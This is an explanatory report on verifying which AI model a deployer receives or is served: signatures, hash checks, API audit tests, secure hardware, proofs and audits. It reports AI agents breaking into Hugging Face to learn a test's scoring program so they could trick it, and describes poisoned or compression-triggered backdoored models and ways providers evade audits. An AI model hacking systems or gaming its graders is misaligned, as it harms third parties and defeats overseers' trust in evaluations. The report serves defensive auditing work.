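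6. The hospital downloads the model and the signature file, hashes every file again and compares the results with the manifest. It then checks the signature, the log entry and the identity on the certificate.

In symbols, if the model has files f₁ to fₙ, the manifest M and the signature σ are

M = {(name₁, H(f₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fₙ))}  and  σ = Sign(private key, M).

One signature is enough for a whole folder of files if it signs a manifest listing each file's hash. An altered file no longer matches its hash in the manifest, and if someone also edits the manifest to match, the signature no longer verifies.

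The hospital must check the signer's identity. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers altered an open model so that it gave a false answer to a question about the first moon landing, and uploaded it under a name one letter away from the real publisher's. They could also have signed it, and the signature would have been valid for their own account. Google (2023) argued that with signatures, a model like this either fails verification or leads directly back to the malicious actor, but the trail may end at a throwaway email account. The public log doesn't prevent a rogue employee from signing a model in the company's name, but the company can notice if somebody there reads the log.

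A signature covers whatever files the provider had when it signed them. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out that sites such as Hugging Face give no indication that an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training. They want developers to sign during training and users to check the signature every time they use the model. If developers sign later, an attacker could change the weights between training and signing, much as hackers altered SolarWinds' updates before the company signed them.

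Wang and colleagues found tools that reported different hashes for what appeared to be the same file, apparently because a project can contain several files with the same name in different folders. With each hash, the hospital should record the file's full path, the hash function used and the date.

### Two downloads from Hugging Face

Suppose the hospital downloaded its model from Hugging Face on 2 June 2026 and saved the hashes. After the breach of 11 to 13 July, it downloads the same version again on 20 July. If all the hashes match, the files are the same, because the chance that two different files share a SHA-256 hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The hospital then knows, without having to trust anyone else's account of the breach, that the intruder did not leave an altered copy of this model on the site.

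Matching hashes still leave some possibilities open:

- The model may have been bad on 2 June, either because someone had already tampered with it or because its provider trained it badly.
- Someone may have replaced the file during the breach and put the original back before 20 July. The hospital's copies would be fine, but a bank that downloaded the model on 12 July might have a bad one.
- Someone may have altered a file that the hospital didn't hash, such as a script that runs when the model loads.

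Different hashes would not prove an attack, since the provider may have corrected a settings file. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes, but an intruder with enough access might be able to alter that too. The hospital should check the provider's signature on the new files or ask the provider to confirm the new hashes through a separate channel. Meanwhile, it can keep using the June copy, which at least predates the breach.

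An institution that saved no hashes in June can ask for them from one that did. A hash of a public model contains nothing confidential and is short enough to send in a text message. The institution could also look for a signature that the provider made before 11 July with a key that Hugging Face never held. The hashes that Hugging Face displays next to large files are weaker evidence, because someone who could replace a file on the site might also be able to replace its hash.

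In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or the small applications that users run on the site. It made a stronger claim about the container images and packages it distributes to others, which it called "verified clean". The notice did not explain how the company had checked either group, and it included no hashes. The company's statement covers millions of models and the whole period of the breach, whereas the hospital's comparison covers one model on two dates. But the hospital can repeat its own comparison at any time, while it has to take the company's statement on trust. If the hashes match, the two kinds of evidence support each other. If they don't, and the provider can't explain the change, the hospital has good reason to doubt the statement.

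### Compressed copies

The hospital may well be running a different file from the one the provider signed. Many people who run models on their own machines use a quantized copy, which stores each weight in, for example, 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. Somebody other than the provider usually makes this copy. It has a different hash, so the provider's signature doesn't cover it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every transformation of a model requires new hashes and a new signature.

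The maker of the compressed copy can sign it, but the signature shows only who made it, not whether it is faithful to the provider's weights. To check that, an outsider would have to compress the original in the same way and compare hashes, as Debian's testers do with programs. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face and found none with enough recorded information to do this. The main missing information was the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. Small differences in how computers round numbers can also change the stored weights, so two honest people may get different files from the same original.

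The common file format has no field for the build environment, so the zero is less serious than it sounds. Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four collections. They couldn't reproduce files in the main compressed format from the published information alone, but after working out one compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe, they reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit. They propose that whoever compresses a model sign a manifest of all the inputs, so that anyone can repeat the work. A hospital with the right staff can also download the signed original and compress it itself.

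Fine-tuning (training a finished model further) also changes the model's hash, so it no longer matches the original's. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) proposes a statistical comparison of weights that can show whether one model descends from another, even after common kinds of further training. This would help a hospital that suspects its vendor of selling a renamed model, but descent from a good model doesn't make the new one safe.

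### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Component lists, hashes and signatures work well for files that the deployer holds and for the ordinary software around a model, but badly for the model's behaviour and for models that the deployer never receives.

| Question after a failure | Ordinary software | Downloaded model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the same version as before? | Compare hashes | Compare hashes | Provider's or host's word |
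| Who released it? | Check the signature | Check the signature, if there is one | The secure connection identifies the company, not the model |
| Does it contain a component with a known security flaw? | Search the SBOM | Search the SBOM of the software that runs the model | Ask for an SBOM of the production environment |
| Could it have a flaw that nobody has reported? | Experts can inspect the code | Inspecting the weights seldom helps; test the model | Test through the API |

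The known flaws in the third row are a risk for AI systems. The programs that load and serve models have security flaws like other software, and some model files contain ordinary code that runs when someone opens them. The intruder at Hugging Face got in through two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets, not through a model's weights. A hospital that keeps good component lists can handle many such flaws with its existing tools.

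Nobody can find defects in a model's weights by reading them. A programmer can find the lines in Log4j's source code that cause Log4Shell and see that a new version has repaired them, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and no line among them makes the model flatter its users. A perfect build record doesn't solve this. Liu and Tsai discuss an attack in which someone prepares weights that seem harmless at full precision but misbehave once compressed. Even if the person who compresses them acts honestly, an outsider reproduces the file exactly, and every hash matches, the hospital still has a malicious model.

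A behavioural fault also has no catalogue number. SBOMs are useful largely because software can match them against a public catalogue of security flaws, where Log4Shell, for example, is listed as CVE-2021-44228. Neither the GPT-4o update that flattered people nor Anthropic's routing error got such a number, so a bank with a perfect inventory of its models would have had no catalogue entry to match it against.

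Providers could still use the VEX format for such faults. When Anthropic published its postmortem in September 2025, it could also have issued a machine-readable notice with a number for the routing error and a status for each platform: fixed on its own service, fixed on Google's cloud, still affected on Bedrock. The insurer's software could have read the notice the same day and alerted the manager that the fix hadn't reached the insurer's host. Like the postmortem, the notice would have been stated evidence, but nobody would have had to find it by chance.

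The most serious limit is that providers never deliver hosted models to their customers. The insurer has no file to hash, so it can't repeat the hospital's comparison. CISA acknowledges that SBOMs don't suit hosted software well, partly because it changes so often that customers could receive more new lists than they can handle.

The model host Replicate names each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available under those hashes. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other six hosts or the nine providers they examined. If the insurer used such a service, it could save the hash with every request and, after a fault, send the same claims to the exact version that sorted them in August. A provider of closed models could do the same without giving away its weights, because the hashes would show only when the weights changed, which is what customers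 want to know.

Abraham and Bucknall go further and write that someone who recorded the hash could later verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical. That holds only if the host is honest and its systems work properly, because the host computes the hash and the customer cannot recompute it without the files. A router like the one that failed at Anthropic could send a request to the wrong server and still return the right hash.

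## Testing and proving which model is being served

To find out which model is answering, a deployer needs evidence from the answers or a proof tied to the computation that produced them. It can test answers on its own through the API, but it usually needs the provider's help to get a proof.

A deployer can send an old prompt again and compare the answers, but the same model can answer the same prompt differently. Much of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Answers often vary even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, sent 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are processing together,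 and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can determine which one the model picks.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this and several other simple checks on open models. At temperature zero, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own machines. Asking models to identify themselves also worked badly. They could usually name their family and developer, but gave correct details of their size or compression less than 5 per cent of the time, and a line in the system prompt could often make them claim to be Meta's Llama. Benchmarks barely distinguished a compressed copy from the original. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test, and 77.8 when compressed to 8 bits.

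### Comparing two sets of answers

Single answers vary too much, so the better tests compare many. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a widely used method, which works as follows:

1. The tester chooses about 25 prompts and collects ten answers to each from a reference. This can be a copy of the model on the tester's own machine or the same API at an earlier date.
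2. The tester collects as many answers from the API now.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. The program computes D = (average matches within the reference set) + (average matches within the API set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets).
5. It then shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recomputes D. If the real D is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the two systems differ.

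Suppose two reference answers agree on average at 12 of 50 positions, two API answers at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer at 10. D is then 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. It would be close to zero if both sets came from the same system. The shuffling shows whether 6 is more than chance would produce.

The test detected compressed and watermarked copies of a model at a median rate of 77.4 per cent, with 250 answers of 50 tokens on each side and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. It was weak at telling 16-bit from full precision. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used a stricter version on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Bedrock and Perplexity had the most failures. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this interest, and its code and data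 are public.

A service can fail the test without giving worse answers. The size of the measured difference between two services only moderately predicted the gap in their coding accuracy. A bank whose service fails should therefore rerun its own task before it complains.

A provider can evade this test in at least two ways. It can use the cheaper model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues took 20 per cent of the answers from a compressed model and the rest from the genuine one, the detection rate fell to about 5 per cent, the rate expected from false alarms alone. The provider can also recognise the fixed test prompts and send those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to avoid recognisable patterns of requests. It compares each API answer with many answers from a genuine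 copy that the tester runs.

Honest hosts cause trouble of a different kind, because they choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repetition. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the observation that such choices shift all the answers a little, while a substitute model produces a few answers that are very unlikely under the claimed one. They run every returned answer through a copy of the claimed model and compute

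z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ measures how improbable token t was under the claimed model, Hₜ is its expected value under that model, and σₜ² is its variance. A program adjusts the temperature until the scores in the batch average zero, which removes most of the harmless shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if the count out of 200 exceeds a limit, which is between five and eight depending on the model and the kind of request.

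Two hundred requests cost under 16 cents. The false alarm rate for honest services with ordinary settings never exceeded 6.9 per cent. When 10 per cent of requests were substituted, the method detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Gao's and Zhu's tests detected nothing at that level of substitution in the cases where the team could compare them, although the team had adapted both tests. Some hosts' 4-bit copies passed the new test, and so did an older version of one model in long answers from its developer's platform. A host that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79 to 99 per cent of the time.

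Mei's and Zhu's methods both require the weights of the claimed model. A hospital could use them to check a host that serves an open model, but an insurer that rents Claude could not.

### Watching one service for changes

The insurer can still compare the API's current outputs with its earlier ones. The cheapest way uses the probabilities that some APIs return with each token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the test prompt is the single letter "x" and the answer is one token. The program averages the logarithm of each candidate token's probability over ten earlier requests and over ten later ones, then takes the mean difference between the two sets of averages. Here too, shuffling the requests between the two sets shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

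In tests on 290 altered versions of five small open models, this method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. It could detect a single step of further training. Sending the letter once an hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices.

They also watched 189 commercial services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They had asked four companies about earlier suspicions, but xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Without confirmation, nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were false alarms.

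The main drawback is that most APIs don't return probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the working services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them. According to Cai and colleagues' list from March 2025, neither Anthropic nor Bedrock did. A provider can also recognise the letter "x" and return stored values, or refuse such short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. OpenAI may have done this for an unrelated reason.

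A later method from the same group needs only the text of the answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, rounding differences make the model alternate between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then always gives the same token.

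To find border inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. The tester then collects 50 reference answers for each of five of them. Every later check takes 15 requests, three for each prompt. In laboratory tests, the method scored 0.9 on the same scale. Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year.

With only three answers per prompt, the false alarm rate is easy to calculate. If two tokens each have a probability of ½, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times with probability 2 × (½)³ = ¼. The probability that this happens for all five prompts in the same check is (¼)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. If that triggered an alarm, hourly checks would produce eight or nine false alarms a year. An insurer that waited for two consecutive alarms would expect fewer than one false alarm a century.

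The researchers watched 53 services for 23 days and found eight shifts that lasted at least four days. One matched a changelog entry from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method didn't work on about a fifth of the 131 services in a wider search, because they yielded no border inputs. It also didn't work on two Bedrock models that hid their reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first token. They left out expensive models, so the results are a weak guide to Claude's larger versions.

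*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a heavier test that doesn't need special prompts for each model. Its Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests, turns the answers into vectors and compares them with an earlier set. It caught a change of model, version, serving software or precision at the next hourly check, but took 18 checks to catch a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The paper gives no false alarm rate. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at a host called Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The detection was correct, but few customers would call that change a fault.

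| Test | What the tester needs | Requests per check | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Genuine weights or saved answers | 250 | 77% median detection, 5% false alarms | Misses substitution of a fifth of requests |
| Mei and colleagues | Genuine weights | 200 | At least 69% detection of 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings; at most 7% false alarms | Misses some compressed copies |
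| Token probabilities | An API that returns them | 10 | Score of 0.915 | Most APIs don't return them |
| Border inputs | Prompts with tied answers | 15 | Score of 0.9 | Fails where the service hides reasoning |
| Stability Monitor | Ordinary API access | 800 | Caught four of five kinds of change at the next check | No published false alarm rate |

This kind of monitoring still seems necessary even though OpenAI's older API returns a "system_fingerprint", a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes over two months, always with the same prompt, settings and account. A single dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 returned 163 different codes. For each of the six model names tested, the most common code came with at most 19 per cent of answers.

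They conclude that the API field can't show that a model is still the one somebody evaluated. That seems right, but the variety of codes doesn't prove that the model's behaviour varied as much. The log probability study, which covered an earlier period, found no change in any of OpenAI's 19 services. A code that varies with the server group could also be very useful after a routing fault, because the insurer could check its saved codes against a list of those linked to the fault. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer API.

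### What the tests would have found in August 2025

All of these tests work best when a change affects every request. Anthropic's routing error affected few of them, so the sample size matters more than the method. Suppose a fault hits each request independently with probability p. The chance that n requests all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the number needed to meet at least one affected request with 95 per cent probability is

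n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Meeting an affected request isn't the same as noticing it, since misrouted requests returned ordinary-looking answers. Suppose a sound server sorts 90 per cent of claims correctly and a faulty one 60 per cent. The average success rate during the fault is then s₂ = 0.9 − 0.3p, compared with s₁ = 0.9 before it. To detect the fall with 80 per cent probability and a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the insurer needs, in each period,

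n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)².

With Anthropic's published rates, the two formulas give:

| Share of requests affected | Where and when | Requests to meet one | Requests per period to notice the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Anthropic's own service, worst hour | 18 | About 740 |
| 0.8% | Anthropic's own service, from 5 August | 373 | About 250,000 |
| 0.18% | Bedrock, at its peak | 1,663 | About 4.9 million |

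An insurer that sends 50,000 requests a fortnight would need ten weeks of traffic to notice the fault when its rate was 0.8 per cent, but that stage lasted only 24 days. At the peak rate, it would need about five hours of traffic, but that rate lasted only an hour. The insurer would also have to know the correct queue for every claim it counted.

Repeating the same test claims in both periods would reduce the number needed. If 3 per cent of sound answers switched between right and wrong by chance, the number needed at 0.8 per cent would drop to about 44,000. At one cent a claim, that would cost $440 per period, about as much as the insurer pays to sort its real claims over the same two weeks or so.

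Both formulas assume that requests are routed independently, but Anthropic's routing was sticky. If a router keeps each batch of 500 requests on one server, 373 test requests in a single batch have a 0.8 per cent chance of hitting the fault, not 95 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the insurer would need to spread them across 373 separate batches. For smaller groups or looser routing, a common correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of requests in a group and r is the correlation between them. The insurer should therefore send test requests in separate sessions at different hours. Even then, the tests can't show what happened to a batch of real claims sent to another server.

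The border input test would have done little better. At the 0.8 per cent misrouting rate, its 15 requests would have had an 11 per cent chance of including a misrouted one, and one odd answer among 15 looks like noise. An insurer should still run such a test, because it costs almost nothing and could reveal a new set of weights or a changed system prompt within a day. But it can't treat a month of normal results as evidence that no requests went wrong.

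### Re-running requests on known weights

Somebody who holds the genuine weights can check individual answers much more closely. The method in *DiFR* relies on the fact that a model's random choices come from a seed, a number that determines every "random" draw. Many serving programs pick the token i with the largest value of ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the model's score for that token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number that the seed determines. The check has four steps:

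1. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed, and the provider generates the answer.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating the answer.
3. At each position, the verifier calculates which token its copy would have picked with the same seed.
4. If the provider's token is different, the verifier records how far its value fell short of the winner's. It averages these gaps over many tokens.

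With an honest provider, more than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a 4-bit copy of a model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Detecting smaller deviations took thousands of tokens. A slightly raised temperature was hard to detect on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model when the two sides used different chips.

This would have been a much better test of the routing error than counting correct answers. An auditor who drew 373 answers at random during the first weeks of August would probably have included a misrouted one. If the wrong servers computed noticeably different probabilities, a long answer from one of them would have stood out. But the insurer's answers are only a few tokens long, so it would have to pool about a hundred to reach 300 tokens. With pooled answers, it could learn that something was wrong with a batch but not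 which claims to reopen.

The method could also detect the compiler bug, which sometimes made Anthropic's servers drop the most likely token. Comparing the output with a correctly working copy of the model would show a large gap wherever that happened. This works only if the verifier doesn't run the same faulty software, because otherwise both sides would make the same mistake.

An older approach, TOPLOC, doesn't need a shared seed. The provider sends a small fingerprint of the model's internal activity with each answer, and the verifier recomputes it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC fails to detect minor deviations such as compression, whereas their own version can identify a 4-bit copy from two tokens. Both methods can be fooled, because the fingerprint shows that the genuine model processed the text but not that it generated it. A dishonest provider could write the answer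 with a cheap model, then run that text through the genuine one to produce a valid fingerprint.

For open models, a deployer can run the check without the provider's cooperation by sending requests at temperature zero, where the seed has no effect, and replaying the answers on its own copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues did this with several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and published code for vLLM, a common serving program. For closed models, only the provider or an auditor with access to the weights can run the check. The deployer then has to trust whoever runs it, and trust that the reference weights are the ones it was promised.

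### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can then attest to what is running there. For a hosted model, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The provider loads the weights, the serving software and its settings into the sealed area.
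2. The chip hashes what it has loaded and signs the hashes with a key that leads back to its manufacturer.
3. The software creates a second key for signing answers, and the chip's signed report ties this key to the hashes.
4. The customer compares the hashes with the values it expects, then checks the signature on each answer.

Cai and colleagues measured how much sealing slows Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at a time, the sealed version produced 2.9 per cent fewer tokens per second, and the first token arrived 16 per cent later. With a single request it ran 15 per cent slower, but commercial servers are rarely that idle. These slowdowns are modest, but the test used a small model on one chip, and the largest models run across many chips.

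The customer must trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the chip's design. It must also know which hashes to expect, which it can compute itself if the model is open. For a closed model, an auditor who has examined the weights would have to publish the hashes, or the customer would have to rely on the provider for them. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation offers no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation system.

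An auditor could run its evaluation inside the same kind of sealed area. If the evaluation report and the live service then showed the same hashes, the customer would have a chain of custody from the tested model to the served one, which model cards don't provide.

Attestation would have been particularly useful for the routing error. If the hashes covered each server's configuration, every misrouted answer would have carried a report from the wrong kind of server. The insurer could have identified the affected claims from its saved reports without waiting for a postmortem. Attestation would have helped less with the compiler bug. The hashes would have changed on 26 August because Anthropic had installed new code, but they would have matched the code that Anthropic intended to run, and a customer would see such changes with every routine update. The reports also wouldn't cover a router or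 safety filter that ran outside the sealed area.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular set of weights produced a given answer from a given prompt, without revealing the weights. It would first publish a commitment, a short value that ties the provider to those weights but doesn't disclose them. It would then compute a proof for each answer, and the customer would check that proof against the prompt, the answer and the commitment.

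The customer would not have to trust a chip manufacturer or an auditor about the computation, but would still need someone to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model in the published evaluation. Otherwise the provider could commit to a bad model and give a valid proof that it had used that model.

Speed is the main obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues report that one system takes about 44 minutes to prove one token from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Another, zkLLM, takes about 13 minutes per token for the 13-billion version, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would need more than 18 days. These systems date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be faster, but the best commercial models are far larger than 13 billion parameters.

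The insurer's claims sorter is unusually easy to check because its answers are so short. If every answer were one token, zkLLM could prove all of a day's roughly 3,600 answers on 34 machines running all day, or a random 30 of them on one machine in under seven hours. The insurer should choose those 30 only after it has received all the answers, so that the provider can't use the right model just for them. This would be practical if a small model from 2023 met the insurer's needs.

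| | Re-running requests | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in a published test | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion |
| Extra cost | One fast pass over each sampled answer | About 3% of output on a busy chip | About 13 minutes per token |
| Whom the customer must still trust | Whoever runs the check and supplies the weights | The chip's manufacturer and whoever vouches for the hashes | Whoever ties the commitment to the evaluated model |
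| What a customer can get now | Can check hosts of open models itself | Must negotiate with the provider | Impractical for large models |

None of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard offered the public any such proof. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that attestation on a commercial scale would need a key-management system that AI services don't yet have. A large bank could reasonably ask for attestation in its next contract. Until then, re-running sampled requests is easier to arrange, since the provider can use its existing machines and let an auditor choose the sample.

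### What a proof of identity leaves open

Even a perfect proof would show only which model ran. When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter people in April 2025, the servers were running the model OpenAI had chosen to release, so every proof would have been valid even though users received bad advice. An agent that breaks into somebody else's computers may also be running the right weights and software.

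A customer whose reports show a new hash on 26 August knows that something changed that day. The customer can't tell from the hash whether the change was a security fix, a new filter or a mistake, or whether it made any answers worse. To find out, the customer needs the provider's change log and a test on its own task.

Most of these methods are also useless for past requests unless somebody kept records at the time. No one can attest to an answer that an ordinary server gave in August. Re-running a request, or proving it later, requires the prompt, the answer, the settings, the seed if the temperature was above zero, and a copy of the weights that were supposed to be in use. Abraham and Bucknall warn that a seed doesn't keep a snapshot available, so the customer's notes are of little use if the provider has deleted the old weights. The two-sample test needs answers from both before and during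 the fault.

The insurer can prepare for that last test cheaply. It can write 25 invented claims, ask the model to choose a queue for each and briefly explain the decision, and collect ten answers to each claim every week. The 250 weekly requests would cost about $2.50 at its usual price. If a notice about a two-week fault appears in the spring, the insurer will have answers from before, during and after the fault. However, if the fault sent 0.8 per cent of requests to the wrong server, only about two of the 250 answers from each affected week would have come from that server.

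## Certificates, auditors and independent investigators

A deployer's own tests cover only the servers that happen to handle them. An outsider given access by the provider can read the routing records, question the engineers and study the server that failed. Large providers already pay outsiders to examine them every year. The resulting reports and certificates are the easiest form of independent evidence for a customer to get, but the least relevant to what it needs after a fault.

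### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data, under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report must cover security, and the company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company picks and pays the auditor, who tests the system and controls as the company describes them. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

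Most of the tests concern procedures. Suppose one control requires a second engineer to approve every change to the servers. The auditor might draw 25 changes from the year's list and check each for that approval. Anthropic's load-balancing change of 29 August 2025, which sharply increased the number of misrouted requests, could have been among the 25 and passed. The auditor would have checked that somebody approved it, but would have had no reason to examine its effect on Sonnet 4's answers.

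Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, is the subject closest to the insurer's problem. The insurer should check whether its provider's report covers it. Even if it does, the criteria suit payroll software, where an output is either right or wrong, much better than a language model that normally missorts one claim in ten.

The company's description should also mention incidents that made it break its commitments to customers, which could help after a security breach. A serving fault is less likely to appear, because a provider that sells its answers "as is" has made few commitments about their quality. The report comes out only after the period it covers ends, so the insurer might wait until the following year for the one that covers August. A provider's report can also leave out the companies it relies on, such as cloud hosts, so a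 Bedrock customer needs AWS's report as well.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, also covers how a company manages its work, but specifically its work on AI. The company must have an AI policy, assess its systems' risks and effects, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A certification body paid by the company examines all this in two stages. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, so it was certified when the three serving bugs degraded answers that August. It may have fully deserved the certificate, because a company can manage its AI work carefully and still install a faulty fix.

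Auditors sometimes certify companies whose security is poor. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued the digital certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and outside auditors had certified it for that work. In July 2011 an intruder used its systems to create more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, reported in *Operation Black Tulip* (2011) that DigiNotar's public web servers ran outdated, unpatched software. One stolen password, which was not very strong, gave access to all the servers that issued certificates.

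DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and brought in outside investigators, who concluded that the company had cancelled all the fraudulent certificates. DigiNotar had missed the one for Google, and the public learned of the breach only when a user in Iran saw a browser warning in late August. DigiNotar's customers had two outside assurances, one about its general security and one about this incident, and both were wrong. A deployer that receives a similar assurance should ask which records the investigators examined.

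### Audit schemes written for AI

Auditors have begun to get instructions better suited to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from an industry group, take SOC 2 and ISO 42001 reports as a starting point. The auditor should obtain them, confirm that they cover the systems for training and serving models, and find out whether the provider corrected earlier problems. Several of the other checks could have a bearing on a fault:

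- whether the provider signs model files, keeps track of their versions and validates them before use
- whether it documents how each version differs from the last
- whether it can detect unauthorised changes to settings, or a model that departs from its expected behaviour
- whether it tests a model again after a repair

An auditor who did all this at Anthropic in 2025 would have asked about the weak evaluations that missed the routing error. But the guidelines are for a yearly assessment, and in most of the checks the auditor confirms whether a process exists. The insurer would learn more from them about the chance of another fault than about the one that had already happened.

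*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first, limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors can query several versions of the model through an API, read its reasoning and the probabilities behind its answers, and turn the safety filters on and off. They also see safety documents, records of management decisions, parts of the training data and information on past incidents, and they interview staff.

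The second level takes months at least. It covers the company's practices more broadly, gives auditors partial access to the inner workings of its systems and unredacted safety documents, and includes some continuous monitoring. The highest level, AAL-4, is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

The levels would help a deployer compare audits of two companies that might otherwise both just say "independently assessed". But the levels only measure how deeply the auditors looked, so an AAL-2 audit of safeguards against biological weapons would be no use to a hospital whose summaries had got worse.

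### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their terms at length and is the fullest example so far of what an outside inquiry can and can't do.

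On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI set the date range, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the final week. The researchers had planned a single two-day visit but came back twice, for six days in all. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits to analyse the data.

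They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for datasets but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the internal model responsible for most of the activity, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The agreement excluded the questions OpenAI's customers cared about most, such as how far the agents had got into OpenAI's systems and whether the repairs would work. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and didn't check it. A reader who found the two documents side by side on 26 August could easily have assumed one confirmed the other.

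Within those limits, the inquiry produced two findings useful to deployers. In a summary on Redwood's website, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model already on sale, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The inquiry also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal the answers to a test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could trick it. A bank that plans to use agents might reasonably worry more about agents tricking a scoring program, because its own staff will also score agents' work automatically.

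### How the investigators checked their data

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which are records of everything an agent did and its written reasoning. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that is fine for studying the attack but can miss agents that did something else. In their drafts, the investigators noted the gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

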